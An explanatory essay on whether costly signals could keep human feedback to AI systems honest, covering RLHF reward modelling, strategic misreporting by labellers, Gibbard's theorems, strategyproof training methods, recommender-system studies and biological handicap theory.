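# When the Cost of Giving Feedback Keeps Human Preference Signals Honest to AI Systems

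## How do AI systems learn from human feedback, and what makes feedback honest?

Human feedback is information from people about how an AI system should behave, which developers use to train it. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that this stage leaves the model prone to reproduce whatever the writing contained, including harmful material. Developers then collect people's judgements and adjust the model towards the behaviour those people favour.

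Feedback is honest when it matches what the person giving it prefers. People whose answers are pooled with everyone else's can sometimes gain by misreporting. Biologists face a similar puzzle in explaining why a chick's begging call would reflect its hunger, when a well-fed chick would also like more food. Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, which biologists have argued about for fifty years, holds that signals are reliable because they are costly or wasteful. Whether cost could also keep feedback to AI systems honest depends on how people give the feedback and on the kind of cost.

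### Four channels

A demonstration is feedback that a person gives by doing the task. For a chatbot, a paid writer composes good answers and the model learns to imitate them. In other settings, developers infer a reward, a numerical score that would explain a person's choices. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) does this with records of medical treatment. Its method uses expert courses of care, and courses in which the patient stayed free of shock, as positive examples, and courses that ended in shock as negative ones. It then searches for a reward that scores the positive examples higher.

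In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. This is the main form of human feedback for language models, largely because, as Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training methods, people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. Most comparisons come from paid annotators whom developers hire through specialist vendors. Lambert describes a typical contract of about $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away while the developer and vendor settle the instructions. Users also supply comparisons, as when ChatGPT displays two answers side by side. The answer options affect the data. An eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of Claude had no midpoint, so annotators had to lean one way, whereas the public leaderboard Arena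 lets visitors call a tie.

A rating is a score for a single response, such as a mark from 1 to 5 or a thumbs-up. The Polish language-model project described in *PLLuM* (2025) collected both ratings and rankings, partly from contracted annotators. These annotators first judged 100 sample items and could continue only if they agreed closely enough with experts. Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data.

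Behaviour is whatever people do while using a product, such as clicking, copying an answer, lingering over it or coming back the next day. Users are not paid for it and often do not think of it as feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) found that mouse movements and head position predicted users' preferences better than the length of a response did. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for complaints and requests for clarification in chat logs. Training on the content of those remarks improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

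Some feedback falls between ratings and behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model on the heart emoji that users of the company's chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose it because it correlated with longer-term satisfaction. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

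Who supplies the feedback also affects what an honest answer would be. Coyne observes that developers sometimes want annotators to judge as the developers would, and sometimes want the annotators' independent views. An annotator who must match an answer key to keep the job has good reason to report what the person who wrote the key would prefer. That can be exactly what the developer wants, but it reveals little about the annotator's own preferences.

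### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements to train an AI in two steps. Developers first use the judgements to train a reward model, a second program that can score any response. They then train the AI to produce responses that score well.

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

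P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so a person should pick A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward, not its absolute level, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

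Fitting the reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from recorded choices. Each choice adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty small. In the example, a person who picks A adds a penalty of 0.31, while a person who picks B adds 1.31. The unexpected choice also produces an adjustment to the scores about 2.7 times as large. The calculation doesn't depend on why the person chose B, so a lie, a mistake and a sincere minority preference all have the same effect.

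The second step raises the average reward of the AI's responses while holding the AI near its starting point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard objective, which in slightly different notation is

average reward − λ × (distance from the original model)

where the distance is a statistical measure of how far the probabilities of responses have moved. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/λ) and rescales. With λ at 0.5, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 7. With λ at 0.2 the factor is almost 150. Halpern and colleagues draw the consequence that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow large in the finished system. Developers usually carry out this step with an algorithm such as PPO or GRPO, though a popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation,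 skips the separate reward model and trains on the comparisons themselves, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) sets out.

Even sparse feedback can change a system's behavior substantially in this way. When Han and colleagues gave predicted hearts a modest weight alongside helpfulness and safety, users left 9.7% more hearts. With a heavier weight, users left 28% more.

### Why feedback can fail to show what someone wants

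Strategic misreporting is the failure closest to the biologists' problem. Someone who finds a chatbot slightly too blunt might rate every blunt answer as terrible, hoping to shift the shared model further than a truthful rating would. Exaggeration can work because training aggregates many people's feedback into one objective or policy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that mainstream RLHF research assumes labels are truthful and leaves out labellers' incentives.

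Feedback can also be unreliable because people put little effort into it. Annotators get tired or lack expertise, and without monitoring they drift into random answers that save them work, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) reports that noise in real preference data often exceeds 20%, but that figure comes from 2023 work and does not separate carelessness from other causes. Users who make little effort mostly give no feedback at all. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) therefore assumes that a user copies an answer only if they both like it and bother to act, so users may have liked an answer that none of them copied.

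Some people try to answer well but still give misleading answers, because they make a mistake or have no settled preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence for this from sixty years of behavioural science. In a 1964 study, people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Other people form a preference on the spot, and it depends on the wording, so a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. Annotators may also understand the question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting.

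Ghafouri and colleagues tested how much annotator inconsistency matters in two feedback datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistency had not simply averaged out. Their test cannot fully distinguish annotators who had no opinion from those who were not reading, and they accept that many tasks with a clearly better answer do measure stable preferences.

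Cost could affect each of these failures differently, though this is an inference from how they arise, and no experiment in these works tests it. A strategic misreporter expects to gain from a false answer, so a cost that falls on false answers could change the decision. A careless annotator is already avoiding the effort of reading properly, and making the task more laborious would probably worsen the answers unless care were also rewarded. A cost might prompt a person with no opinion to think about the question or to skip it. Skipping would at least keep an empty answer out of the data, but a cost cannot create a settled preference.

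### The signalling game

Economists and biologists study the strategic problem with a model called a signalling game. A signaller has a hidden state, something the receiver would like to know and cannot observe directly, such as a chick's hunger. The signaller sends a signal, an act or trait that influences the receiver, and the receiver chooses a response. In the notation of Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, a signaller in state q who sends signal s and gets response r ends up with

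H(q, r) − D(q, s)

where H is the value of the response to the signaller and D is the cost of the signal. The receiver has its own payoff, which also depends on q and r. There is a conflict of interest when the two would choose different responses for the same hidden state: the chick wants more food than its parent does best to give.

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for sending signals and one for responding to them, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The receiver can identify the signaller's state exactly if signallers in different states always send different signals, but learns nothing if they all send the same one.

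Applying this to AI is again an inference. The hidden state becomes what a person prefers, the signal becomes a demonstration, comparison, rating or click, and the response becomes the change in the trained system. The fit is imperfect in two ways. First, a training run has many signallers at once, whose interests may conflict with one another's rather than with the developer's. Second, a developer normally fixes the training procedure before the feedback arrives, whereas the receiver in a basic signalling game cannot commit to a response in advance. This helps the developer, because committing to a rule lets a receiver bring about more outcomes.

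### When talk is cheap

Cheap talk consists of messages that cost the same, usually nothing, whether they are true or false. Most ratings are close to cheap talk, since tapping four stars takes no more effort than tapping five. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that people won't always use such messages to share what they know, but that the messages should sometimes be believed.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that when the sender and receiver of cheap talk want somewhat different things, the sender can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies. They also proved that the more similar the two sides' preferences are, the more the receiver learns in the best available equilibrium.

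For example, suppose the harmfulness of some type of answer is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and a rater knows the value but the developer does not. The developer wants a filter exactly as strict as the harm warrants, and the rater wants it 0.1 stricter. If the developer took reports literally, the rater would add 0.1 to every report, the developer would learn to subtract it, and exact reporting would break down. The rater can still credibly report whether the harm is below or above 0.3, and the developer responds with a strictness of 0.15 or 0.65, respectively. A rater who sees harm of exactly 0.3 wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no rater gains by switching messages. If the rater's bias shrinks to 0.05, the reports can distinguish three ranges. If it is 0.25 or more, the rater can convey nothing. These figures follow from a formula for this kind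 of conflict that Wolitzky (2024) derives in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides.

People whose interests conflict can also have some interests in common. In Wolitzky's example, a seller with two goods wants only to make a sale. The buyer has no reason to believe a claim that both are excellent, but the seller can credibly say which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, a rater who would inflate every score might still rank two responses truthfully, provided the rater has no stake in which one wins. Someone trying to steer the model usually does have a stake.

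### What a signal costs, and what a lie costs

"Cost" has two meanings in this subject. The realised cost of a signal is what an honest signaller gives up to send it. The cost of lying is how much worse off a person is for sending a false signal instead of the true one, before counting the effect of the receiver's response.

A swimming coach who wants to know which club members are natural early risers could let them show it by turning up at six in the morning instead of ten. An early riser is awake anyway and loses almost nothing by coming at six. A late sleeper who does so to impress the coach loses several hours of sleep, whether or not the coach is impressed. The realised cost is near zero, while the cost of lying is high. If the coach instead charged every member £20 to fill in a form with a box marked "early riser", the realised cost would rise to £20, but the cost of lying would be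 zero, because ticking the box falsely costs no more than leaving it empty.

Lachmann and colleagues make the same separation with an extreme case. In their toy model, an animal can signal any quality up to its true one at no cost, but signalling a higher one is fatal. Every animal therefore signals its true quality at no cost. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) lets the cost of lying vary, using a number k to set how steeply it rises as a claim moves away from the truth. When k is zero, messages are cheap talk. When k is above zero, the cost may come from penalties after an audit, the labour of falsifying evidence, or a dislike of lying.

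People may still exaggerate when lying is costly. In Kartik's model, the sender always wants a higher response than the receiver would choose if it knew the truth. Almost every sender therefore exaggerates somewhat, the receiver discounts what it hears, and senders near the top cluster on the highest messages. Reports come close to the truth only when k, the intensity of the lying cost, becomes very large. Ratings that are nearly all five stars fit this pattern, although indifference or real satisfaction could also produce them. If a developer responded by making the rating form longer, every rating would take more effort, but a false five stars would still take no more effort than a true four.

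## Why does pooling feedback reward misreporting?

Suppose three people share a chatbot and must choose how much detail it gives about medicines, on a scale from 0 to 10. They want 3, 5 and 8, and the system adopts the mean of their reports. Honest reports give 5.33. If the third person reports 10 instead of 8, the mean rises to 6, which is closer to what that person wants. The first person can respond by reporting 0, which lowers the mean to 5. None of the three can now do better by changing their own report. The developer sees reports ranging from 0 to 10, although the actual preferences range only from 3 to 8.

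Taking the median, or middle report, removes the incentive to misreport. The median is 5 when everyone is honest, and it stays at 5 when the third person reports 10. That person can move it only by reporting less than 5, which takes it further from 8. Likewise, the first person can move it only by reporting more than 5, which takes it further from the score they want. Honesty is each person's best choice whatever the others report, and economists call a rule with this property strategyproof.

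The median's protection against misreporting assumes that each person has one favourite setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Suppose instead that the third person wants full detail (8), would accept a short answer that sends people to a pharmacist (3), and thinks half an explanation (5) is the most dangerous option. By reporting 3, that person moves the median from 5 to 3 and gains from the lie.

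### Gibbard's theorems

Without such a limit on preferences, almost every rule rewards lying in some situation. Allan Gibbard proved this for voting rules that leave nothing to chance in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975. Their theorem covers any such rule that can select at least three different options and lets voters rank the options in any order. Either the same voter always decides the result, or a voter can get a better result by misreporting in some situation.

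Choosing at random partly solves the problem. If the three people draw a name from a hat and adopt that person's wish, nobody gains by lying, because a report matters only when its sender wins the draw. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that strategyproof rules for ranked ballots can do little more than this. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result to any procedure in which finitely many people each choose an action and the actions together fix the odds of each outcome. If everyone always has a best action regardless of what others do, the procedure amounts to a lottery over rules of two kinds: those where only one person can influence the outcome, and those where only two fixed options can win. A majority vote between two options picked at random is an example of the second kind.

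The 1978 theorem applies to AI training because a training run is a procedure of this kind. Each person's action is their feedback, and the outcome is the trained system, whose answers usually involve chance. The theorem holds whether people rank, rate, compare or click, so a developer cannot avoid it by redesigning the feedback form. It does assume that people may have any preferences at all, an assumption the median rule drops, and that they care only about the outcome. Costly demonstrations and payments can offer a way around the theorem because they make the report itself matter to the person who sends it.

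### What one strategic labeller can do

Gibbard's results don't show how much harm a lie can do. Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues worked this out for reward models in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In their set-up, each of k labellers compares the responses in a fixed set of pairs. A labeller's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as detail and warmth. An honest labeller picks with the Bradley–Terry probabilities given by their true weights, while a strategic labeller picks as if they had different weights. Labellers care about how the finished system behaves, and the developer wants to maximise their average reward.

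In the simplest example, labeller 1 cares only about detail and labeller 2 only about warmth. Response A has 0.5 of each, while response B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. Labeller 1 prefers B, so they pretend to dislike warmth as much as they like detail.

| Response | True reward, labeller 1 | True reward, labeller 2 | Total if both are honest | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
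| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A system that maximises the total chooses response A when the labellers are honest and response B after the lie. Labeller 1's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and labeller 2 gets nothing. The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to maximise the worst-off labeller's reward, if the labellers' tastes differ slightly from those in this example.

A labeller who misreports can harm the others far more than they themselves gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this with a case that has three features. Suppose ten labellers each put a weight of 0.1 on the first feature, an eleventh puts a weight of 1 on the second, and nobody cares about the third. Response A has 0.9999 of the first feature. Response B has 0.01 of the second and 0.99995 of the third. With honest reports, A wins by 0.9999 to 0.01. If the eleventh labeller instead claims to care only about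 the third feature, with a weight of 1, B scores 0.99995 and narrowly wins. The eleventh labeller gains 0.01, while the other ten lose a total of 0.9999.

More data wouldn't help, because the system has learned the reported weights perfectly. But this is a worst case that relies on the other ten having mild preferences. If each of them put a weight of 1 on the first feature, A would be worth almost 10 and the lie would fail.

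### Why strategyproof training is expensive

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof training method, meaning one that no labeller can manipulate, must sometimes do very badly. Their proof turns an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a possible response, and each voter becomes a labeller who gives a reward of 1 to their favourite, almost 1 to their second choice and almost 0 to everything else. A strategyproof training method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so Gibbard's theorems, which limit such rules, also limit the training method.

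If the method always follows one labeller, it fails when that labeller's favourite is everyone else's last choice. The favourite gives an average reward of about 1/k, although another response would have given almost 1. If the method can only choose between two fixed responses, it fails when nobody likes either.

The argument needs a further step for methods that use chance. Suppose every labeller has a different favourite but they all share the same second choice, which would give each of them a reward of almost 1. A lottery over single labellers never selects it, and a lottery over pairs of options can't give a high probability to every possible second choice if there are enough of them. The average reward is again about 1/k. In the worst case, the loss is therefore at least (k − 1)/k of the best achievable reward, so with ten labellers, a method that nobody can manipulate may deliver only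 a tenth of what was possible.

These bounds say nothing about typical groups. If labellers mostly agree, following one of them at random costs little.

### A median rule for reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose the pessimistic median, a method that gives up perfect strategyproofness and adds assumptions to avoid the worst case. It estimates each labeller's weights separately, with a margin of error, then takes the median weight across labellers for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, several medians are possible, and the method chooses the system that does best under the least favourable of them.

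It is easiest to see why the method discourages lying when the weights are known exactly. The method then pushes each feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. This is in effect a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature, and a person who wants more gains nothing by voting for less.

That argument works only if the system can raise or lower every feature independently. In the example with detail and warmth, the choice was between 0.5 of both and 0.75 of one alone, so a labeller could get more detail by pretending to dislike warmth. Many qualities of real answers conflict in a similar way, such as brevity and completeness, so this is a strong assumption. The method also assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and it requires a record of which labeller gave which answers, whereas ordinary RLHF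 usually pools them anonymously.

With limited data, errors in the estimates can reopen a small opportunity to gain. Leaving out minor factors, the largest possible gain from lying is proportional to

κ × √(d / n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons from each labeller, and κ is larger when a labeller's comparisons cover the range of possible systems poorly. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. The comparisons have to cover systems that only a lie would produce, as well as the best one, because otherwise a labeller could exploit the gap.

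The method's shortfall from the best possible system has two parts, which grow with √(d / k) and k × √(d / n). More labellers reduce the first part but increase the second. With ten times as many labellers, each would have to supply a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant.

The guarantee also requires the median weight to be close to the average weight, which may not hold when preferences are skewed. If six people in ten give a feature a weight of −0.1 and the other four give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.34 but the median is −0.1. The method would then minimise the feature, even though it would do the group far more good than harm.

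### The voting rule inside ordinary RLHF

Ordinary RLHF implicitly applies a voting rule to labellers' preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on many people's comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, assuming unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate more points the higher each voter ranks them. In RLHF, a response's Borda count is the average probability that a labeller prefers it to another response.

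Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count can reward misreporting. In an example with five labellers and three responses, three labellers rank the responses A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. The table shows the share of labellers who prefer each response to each of the others.

| | Honest reports | After the two labellers lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 against B, 1.0 against C: total 1.6 | 0.6 against B, 0.6 against C: total 1.2 |
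| B | 0.4 against A, 1.0 against C: total 1.4 | 0.4 against A, 1.0 against C: total 1.4 |
| C | 0 against both: total 0 | 0.4 against A, 0 against B: total 0.4 |

The two labellers in the minority lied only when they compared A with C. They claimed to prefer C, a response nobody likes, and this pulled A's score below B's. They told the truth when they compared A with B, the comparison they cared about, so a developer who checked only that comparison would find nothing wrong.

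The Borda count can also treat honest people badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. A minority badly needs that information. Comparisons record which answer each person prefers but not how much it matters to them, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. The same work proves that no method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the average benefit. A low-income student therefore has an incentive to rank rival answers lower than she really would, as the two labellers did.

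Real datasets don't contain every pair equally often, so the match with the Borda count is inexact. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that when majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the learned scores depend on which of these comparisons the data contain. Whoever selects the pairs can therefore influence the result, even if every labeller is honest.

### When pooled comparisons are safe

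*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this by proving that pooled RLHF can be strategyproof. The proof assumes that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the system faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. Under these assumptions, the trained system has the same average effect on each person as one that answers every question by picking a labeller at random and following their choice. If labellers always pick the response they prefer, none can gain by lying.

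This fits Gibbard's theorem, since drawing a labeller at random is one of the few rules that it allows. In the Borda example, the system gave everyone the response with the highest score, so a small change in scores changed which response everyone got. The system that Wojtowicz and colleagues study instead keeps choosing between responses in proportions that reflect the labels. There, the net effect of the two labellers' lie would be to sometimes give people C instead of A, though the liars prefer A. The second step of RLHF usually sharpens the differences between scores, and the proof doesn't cover a system that has been heavily sharpened. Harder optimisation therefore seems to make lying more worthwhile, but this is an inference from combining the two results.

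The proof also depends on labellers being consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an honest person who slightly prefers A still picks B some of the time. That person would gain influence by choosing A every time, without ever misstating which response is better. Whether this counts as lying is debatable. Kleine Buening and colleagues define honesty by a person's probability of picking each response, partly to distinguish manipulation from people correcting their own random errors.

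The drawback of this kind of safety is that following random individuals can miss a compromise that would suit everyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit in the worst case, which arises when a few people care intensely and a large majority leans slightly the other way. They also estimated the loss from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers (from 2,387 annotators). Drawing people at random lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit in all four, but some chatbot annotators would have been better off if the system had chosen its answers by coin toss.

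### Do people adapt their feedback?

Most of the evidence on whether people take these opportunities comes from recommender systems, which choose songs, videos or posts based on users' past behaviour. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it and analysed data from 657 of them. Participants listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told half of them that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about the general population's taste. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. The player chose every song at random, so any difference in behaviour had to come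 from what people believed.

Participants who thought likes and dislikes mattered most gave 11.7 of them on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered most. The prospect of personal recommendations added 3.6 likes and dislikes and 3 quick skips. Participants were probably not just doing what the researchers seemed to want, because those told about listening time gave fewer likes than the uninformed group, although their instructions did not mention likes. The effect on listening time was weaker, and average times did not differ significantly between the groups with different information.

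Participants in the study also answered a question about whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described clearly doing so, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. These shares are rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as clear cases had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also included examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to remember doing it.

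A person who adapts by pressing "like" more often because likes count is not necessarily misreporting, since every like may be sincere. But some participants described giving false signals. One hated a Blink-182 song but pressed "like" anyway to hear more punk. Others ignored songs they enjoyed so that the service would not flood them with similar ones.

In *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023), Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata also found from a large online survey that people choose content partly to influence later recommendations. They model this as a signalling game in which the system commits to a policy and then learns from what users choose in an opening phase. According to Cen and colleagues, the model shows how users may exaggerate their differences from people with other tastes, which affects minorities in particular. A jazz lover who also enjoys chart hits might skip the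 hits to avoid looking like a typical pop fan. One remedy, described in a talk abstract from Caltech's Linde Institute, is to tell users that the system won't base recommendations on content that everyone likes, so they can enjoy it freely.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), however, predicts that users of most recommender systems will largely not act strategically. The music experiment is evidence against this prediction, but its participants received explicit hints about how the algorithm worked, which real platforms rarely provide.

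### Steering for oneself and steering for everyone

The listeners in these studies were mostly trying to improve their own recommendations. A music service also wants them to like what it plays, so listeners and the service have similar goals. Even the false "like" for Blink-182 was meant to help the algorithm. In Gibbard's theorems, by contrast, people share one outcome and disagree about what it should be.

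Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, provide evidence closer to that case. They surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. Of 20 answers about deliberate interaction, 16 mentioned promoting sources the person liked or morally supported. Of 20 answers about avoidance, 8 mentioned shielding others from harmful content and 7 mentioned politics. The sample is small and the behaviour is self-reported. Users also organise campaigns. For example, TikTok's book community boosted marginalised authors whose work members believed the algorithm was suppressing.

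Such campaigns can improve a system. Fedorova and colleagues simulated one using Goodreads reading records and a recommender built on a small language model. In the simulation, 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books added some niche titles and authors to their records. Recommendations improved significantly for readers who really wanted those niche books, and overall accuracy barely changed. The false data made up for the recommender's tendency to overlook minority tastes. But a group with worse intentions could use the same method. A campaign that enlisted 80% of mainstream readers would also be extraordinarily large.

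None of these studies observed labellers or chatbot users trying to steer a shared language model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of the wider field, lists strategic manipulation as an unsolved problem. Lone users probably have little reason to try it. If a system averages 10,000 ratings, one person who exaggerates by 2 points moves the result by 0.0002, and even a slight cost of lying could outweigh the benefit. A thousand people acting together would move it by 0.2, and they would have more influence where most users give no feedback. The heart emojis that Meta used as feedback were so rare that a user who gave one to every message would produce as many as a thousand typical users.

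## Does a signal have to be costly to be honest?

A slight cost may be enough to deter a lone exaggerator. Mathematical work has shown that signals don't always have to be costly for honest animals, although Zahavi thought they did and most biologists agreed with him for years. Honest signallers do have to bear a cost in some cases, one of which resembles people reporting their preferences.

### Zahavi's handicap

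Darwin explained ornaments such as the peacock's train by females' preference for them, but he could not explain the preference. A long train makes a male easier for predators to see and perhaps makes it harder for him to escape. Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, argued that the train is useful to females because of this danger. A male who has survived with one has passed a test of his quality that a male without one has not faced.

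Suppose that 100 strong males and 100 weak males grow long trains, and predators then kill 20 of the strong ones and 80 of the weak ones. Of the 100 survivors, 80 are strong. A female who picks a survivor at random has an 80% chance of getting a strong mate, compared with 50% before the predators came.

*The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) describes the strong resistance the idea met. Sons inherit their father's burden as well as his quality, and three early mathematical models failed to support the argument. Richard Dawkins objected that the same logic would favour males with only one leg and one eye. *Costly signalling theories* (Fraser, 2011) distinguishes this first version from a second, which Zahavi published in 1977. In the second version, each male grows only as large an ornament as his condition allows, so weak males signal less instead of dying from the attempt.

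Zahavi also came to argue that signals must be wasteful. In a 1997 book with Avishag Zahavi, he wrote that "the waste itself" makes an advertisement reliable, because only an animal with plenty to spare can bear the waste. He proposed that signals evolve under a special kind of selection that favours waste over efficiency. Penn and Számadó reply that if a display gains a male more offspring than it loses him, it is a good investment and not a waste.

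### Spence's graduates

The economist Michael Spence had published a similar theory about people in 1973, in *Job Market Signaling*. In his model, employers can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Some applicants produce 1 and others produce 2, and education makes nobody more productive. An amount of education y costs the less productive applicants y, while the more productive ones find studying easier and bear a cost of only y/2.

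Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units then raises an applicant's wage by 1. The more productive applicants do so because it costs them only 0.75, while the others don't because it would cost them 1.5. Employers can therefore infer productivity from education even if it teaches nothing useful.

The same reasoning covers any signal that an animal or person either sends or does not send. If the signal wins a response worth V, then signalling is honest when

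extra cost for those with the quality < V < extra cost for those without it

where the extra cost is how much more it costs to send the signal than to stay silent. The first inequality makes the signal worth sending for those who have the quality, and the second makes it not worth faking. In Spence's example, any threshold between 1 and 2 satisfies both conditions. The productive applicants pay only a little over 0.5 at the lowest thresholds and almost 1 at the highest, although the signal is equally honest throughout.

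### Grafen's males

Most biologists accepted the handicap principle after Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, expressed it in mathematics. In Grafen's worked example, a male's quality q is a number between 0 and 1, and he can choose any level of display a from 1 upwards. His chance of survival is q^a. Females see the display and infer a quality p from it, which gives a surviving male a number of mates proportional to p^r. The constant r is larger when females are choosier. His fitness, meaning his expected success in leaving offspring, is

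p^r × q^a

One more unit of display multiplies a male's chance of surviving by his quality, q. This halves the chance for a male with a quality of 0.5 and cuts it by 20% for a male with a quality of 0.8. If the extra unit wins either male 1.5 times as many mates, it multiplies the weaker male's fitness by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and the stronger male's by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so only the stronger male should display more.

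The size of the survival loss alone could not have made the two males behave differently. If the extra unit of display halved both males' survival, neither would display more for 1.5 times as many mates, and both would for 2.5 times as many. A display that reduced survival much less could make them behave differently if it harmed the weaker male more. If it multiplied the weaker male's survival by 0.95 and the stronger's by 0.99, and won each of them 1.03 times as many mates, displaying would lower the weaker male's fitness by about 2% and raise the stronger's by about 2%.

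Grafen also worked out how much each male displays when females judge every male correctly and no male can do better by changing his display. At this equilibrium, the mates a male would gain from slightly more display exactly offset the survival he would lose. The solution is

a = 1 − r × ln(ln q / ln q₀)

where q₀ is the quality of the worst male in the population. The table uses this formula with r = 3 and q₀ = 0.2.

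| | Male with q = 0.5 | Male with q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest display | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Chance of survival | 0.087 | 0.213 |
| Fitness if honest | 0.011 | 0.109 |
| Fitness if he copies the other male's display | 0.004 | 0.057 |

If the weaker male copied the stronger one's display, he would get about four times as many mates but be less than a tenth as likely to survive, so he does better by being honest. If the stronger male displayed less, he would double his chance of survival but lose about three quarters of his mates.

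In this example, honest signalling lowers the better male's chance of survival from 0.8, with the minimum display, to 0.213. Grafen concluded that persuasive signalling "necessarily involves waste" and that any character which signals quality must be a handicap. But much of that loss comes from the other males in the example. He has to outdo slightly worse males, who have to outdo males slightly worse than them, and so on down to the worst. If the worst male had a quality of 0.4 instead of 0.2, the same formula would give the same male a survival chance of 0.31. As the worst male's quality approaches zero, the displays of the males above him grow without limit.

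### Changing the expense without changing the honesty

The two-type condition compares signalling with staying silent, so an amount added to both options cancels out. Suppose the response is worth 10, signalling costs 4 for animals with the quality and 15 for those without it, and silence costs nothing. The table shows what happens when every animal loses an additional 20 whether or not it signals, and when every animal instead receives 7. Negative costs are gains.

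| | With the quality: silent | With the quality: signalling | Without the quality: silent | Without the quality: signalling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 0 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| Everyone pays 20 | 20 | 24 | 20 | 35 |
| Everyone receives 7 | −7 | −3 | −7 | 8 |

In every row, signalling costs an extra 4 for animals with the quality and an extra 15 for those without it, so only the first group signals. But the realised cost of an honest signal changes from 4 to 24 to −3 across the rows. In the last row, honest signallers have a net gain of 3 even before anyone responds to them.

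This assumes that no animal can leave. The response is worth only 10, so an animal that could avoid the charge of 20 by staying away would do so. The charge would then drive animals out of the system without making those that remained any more honest.

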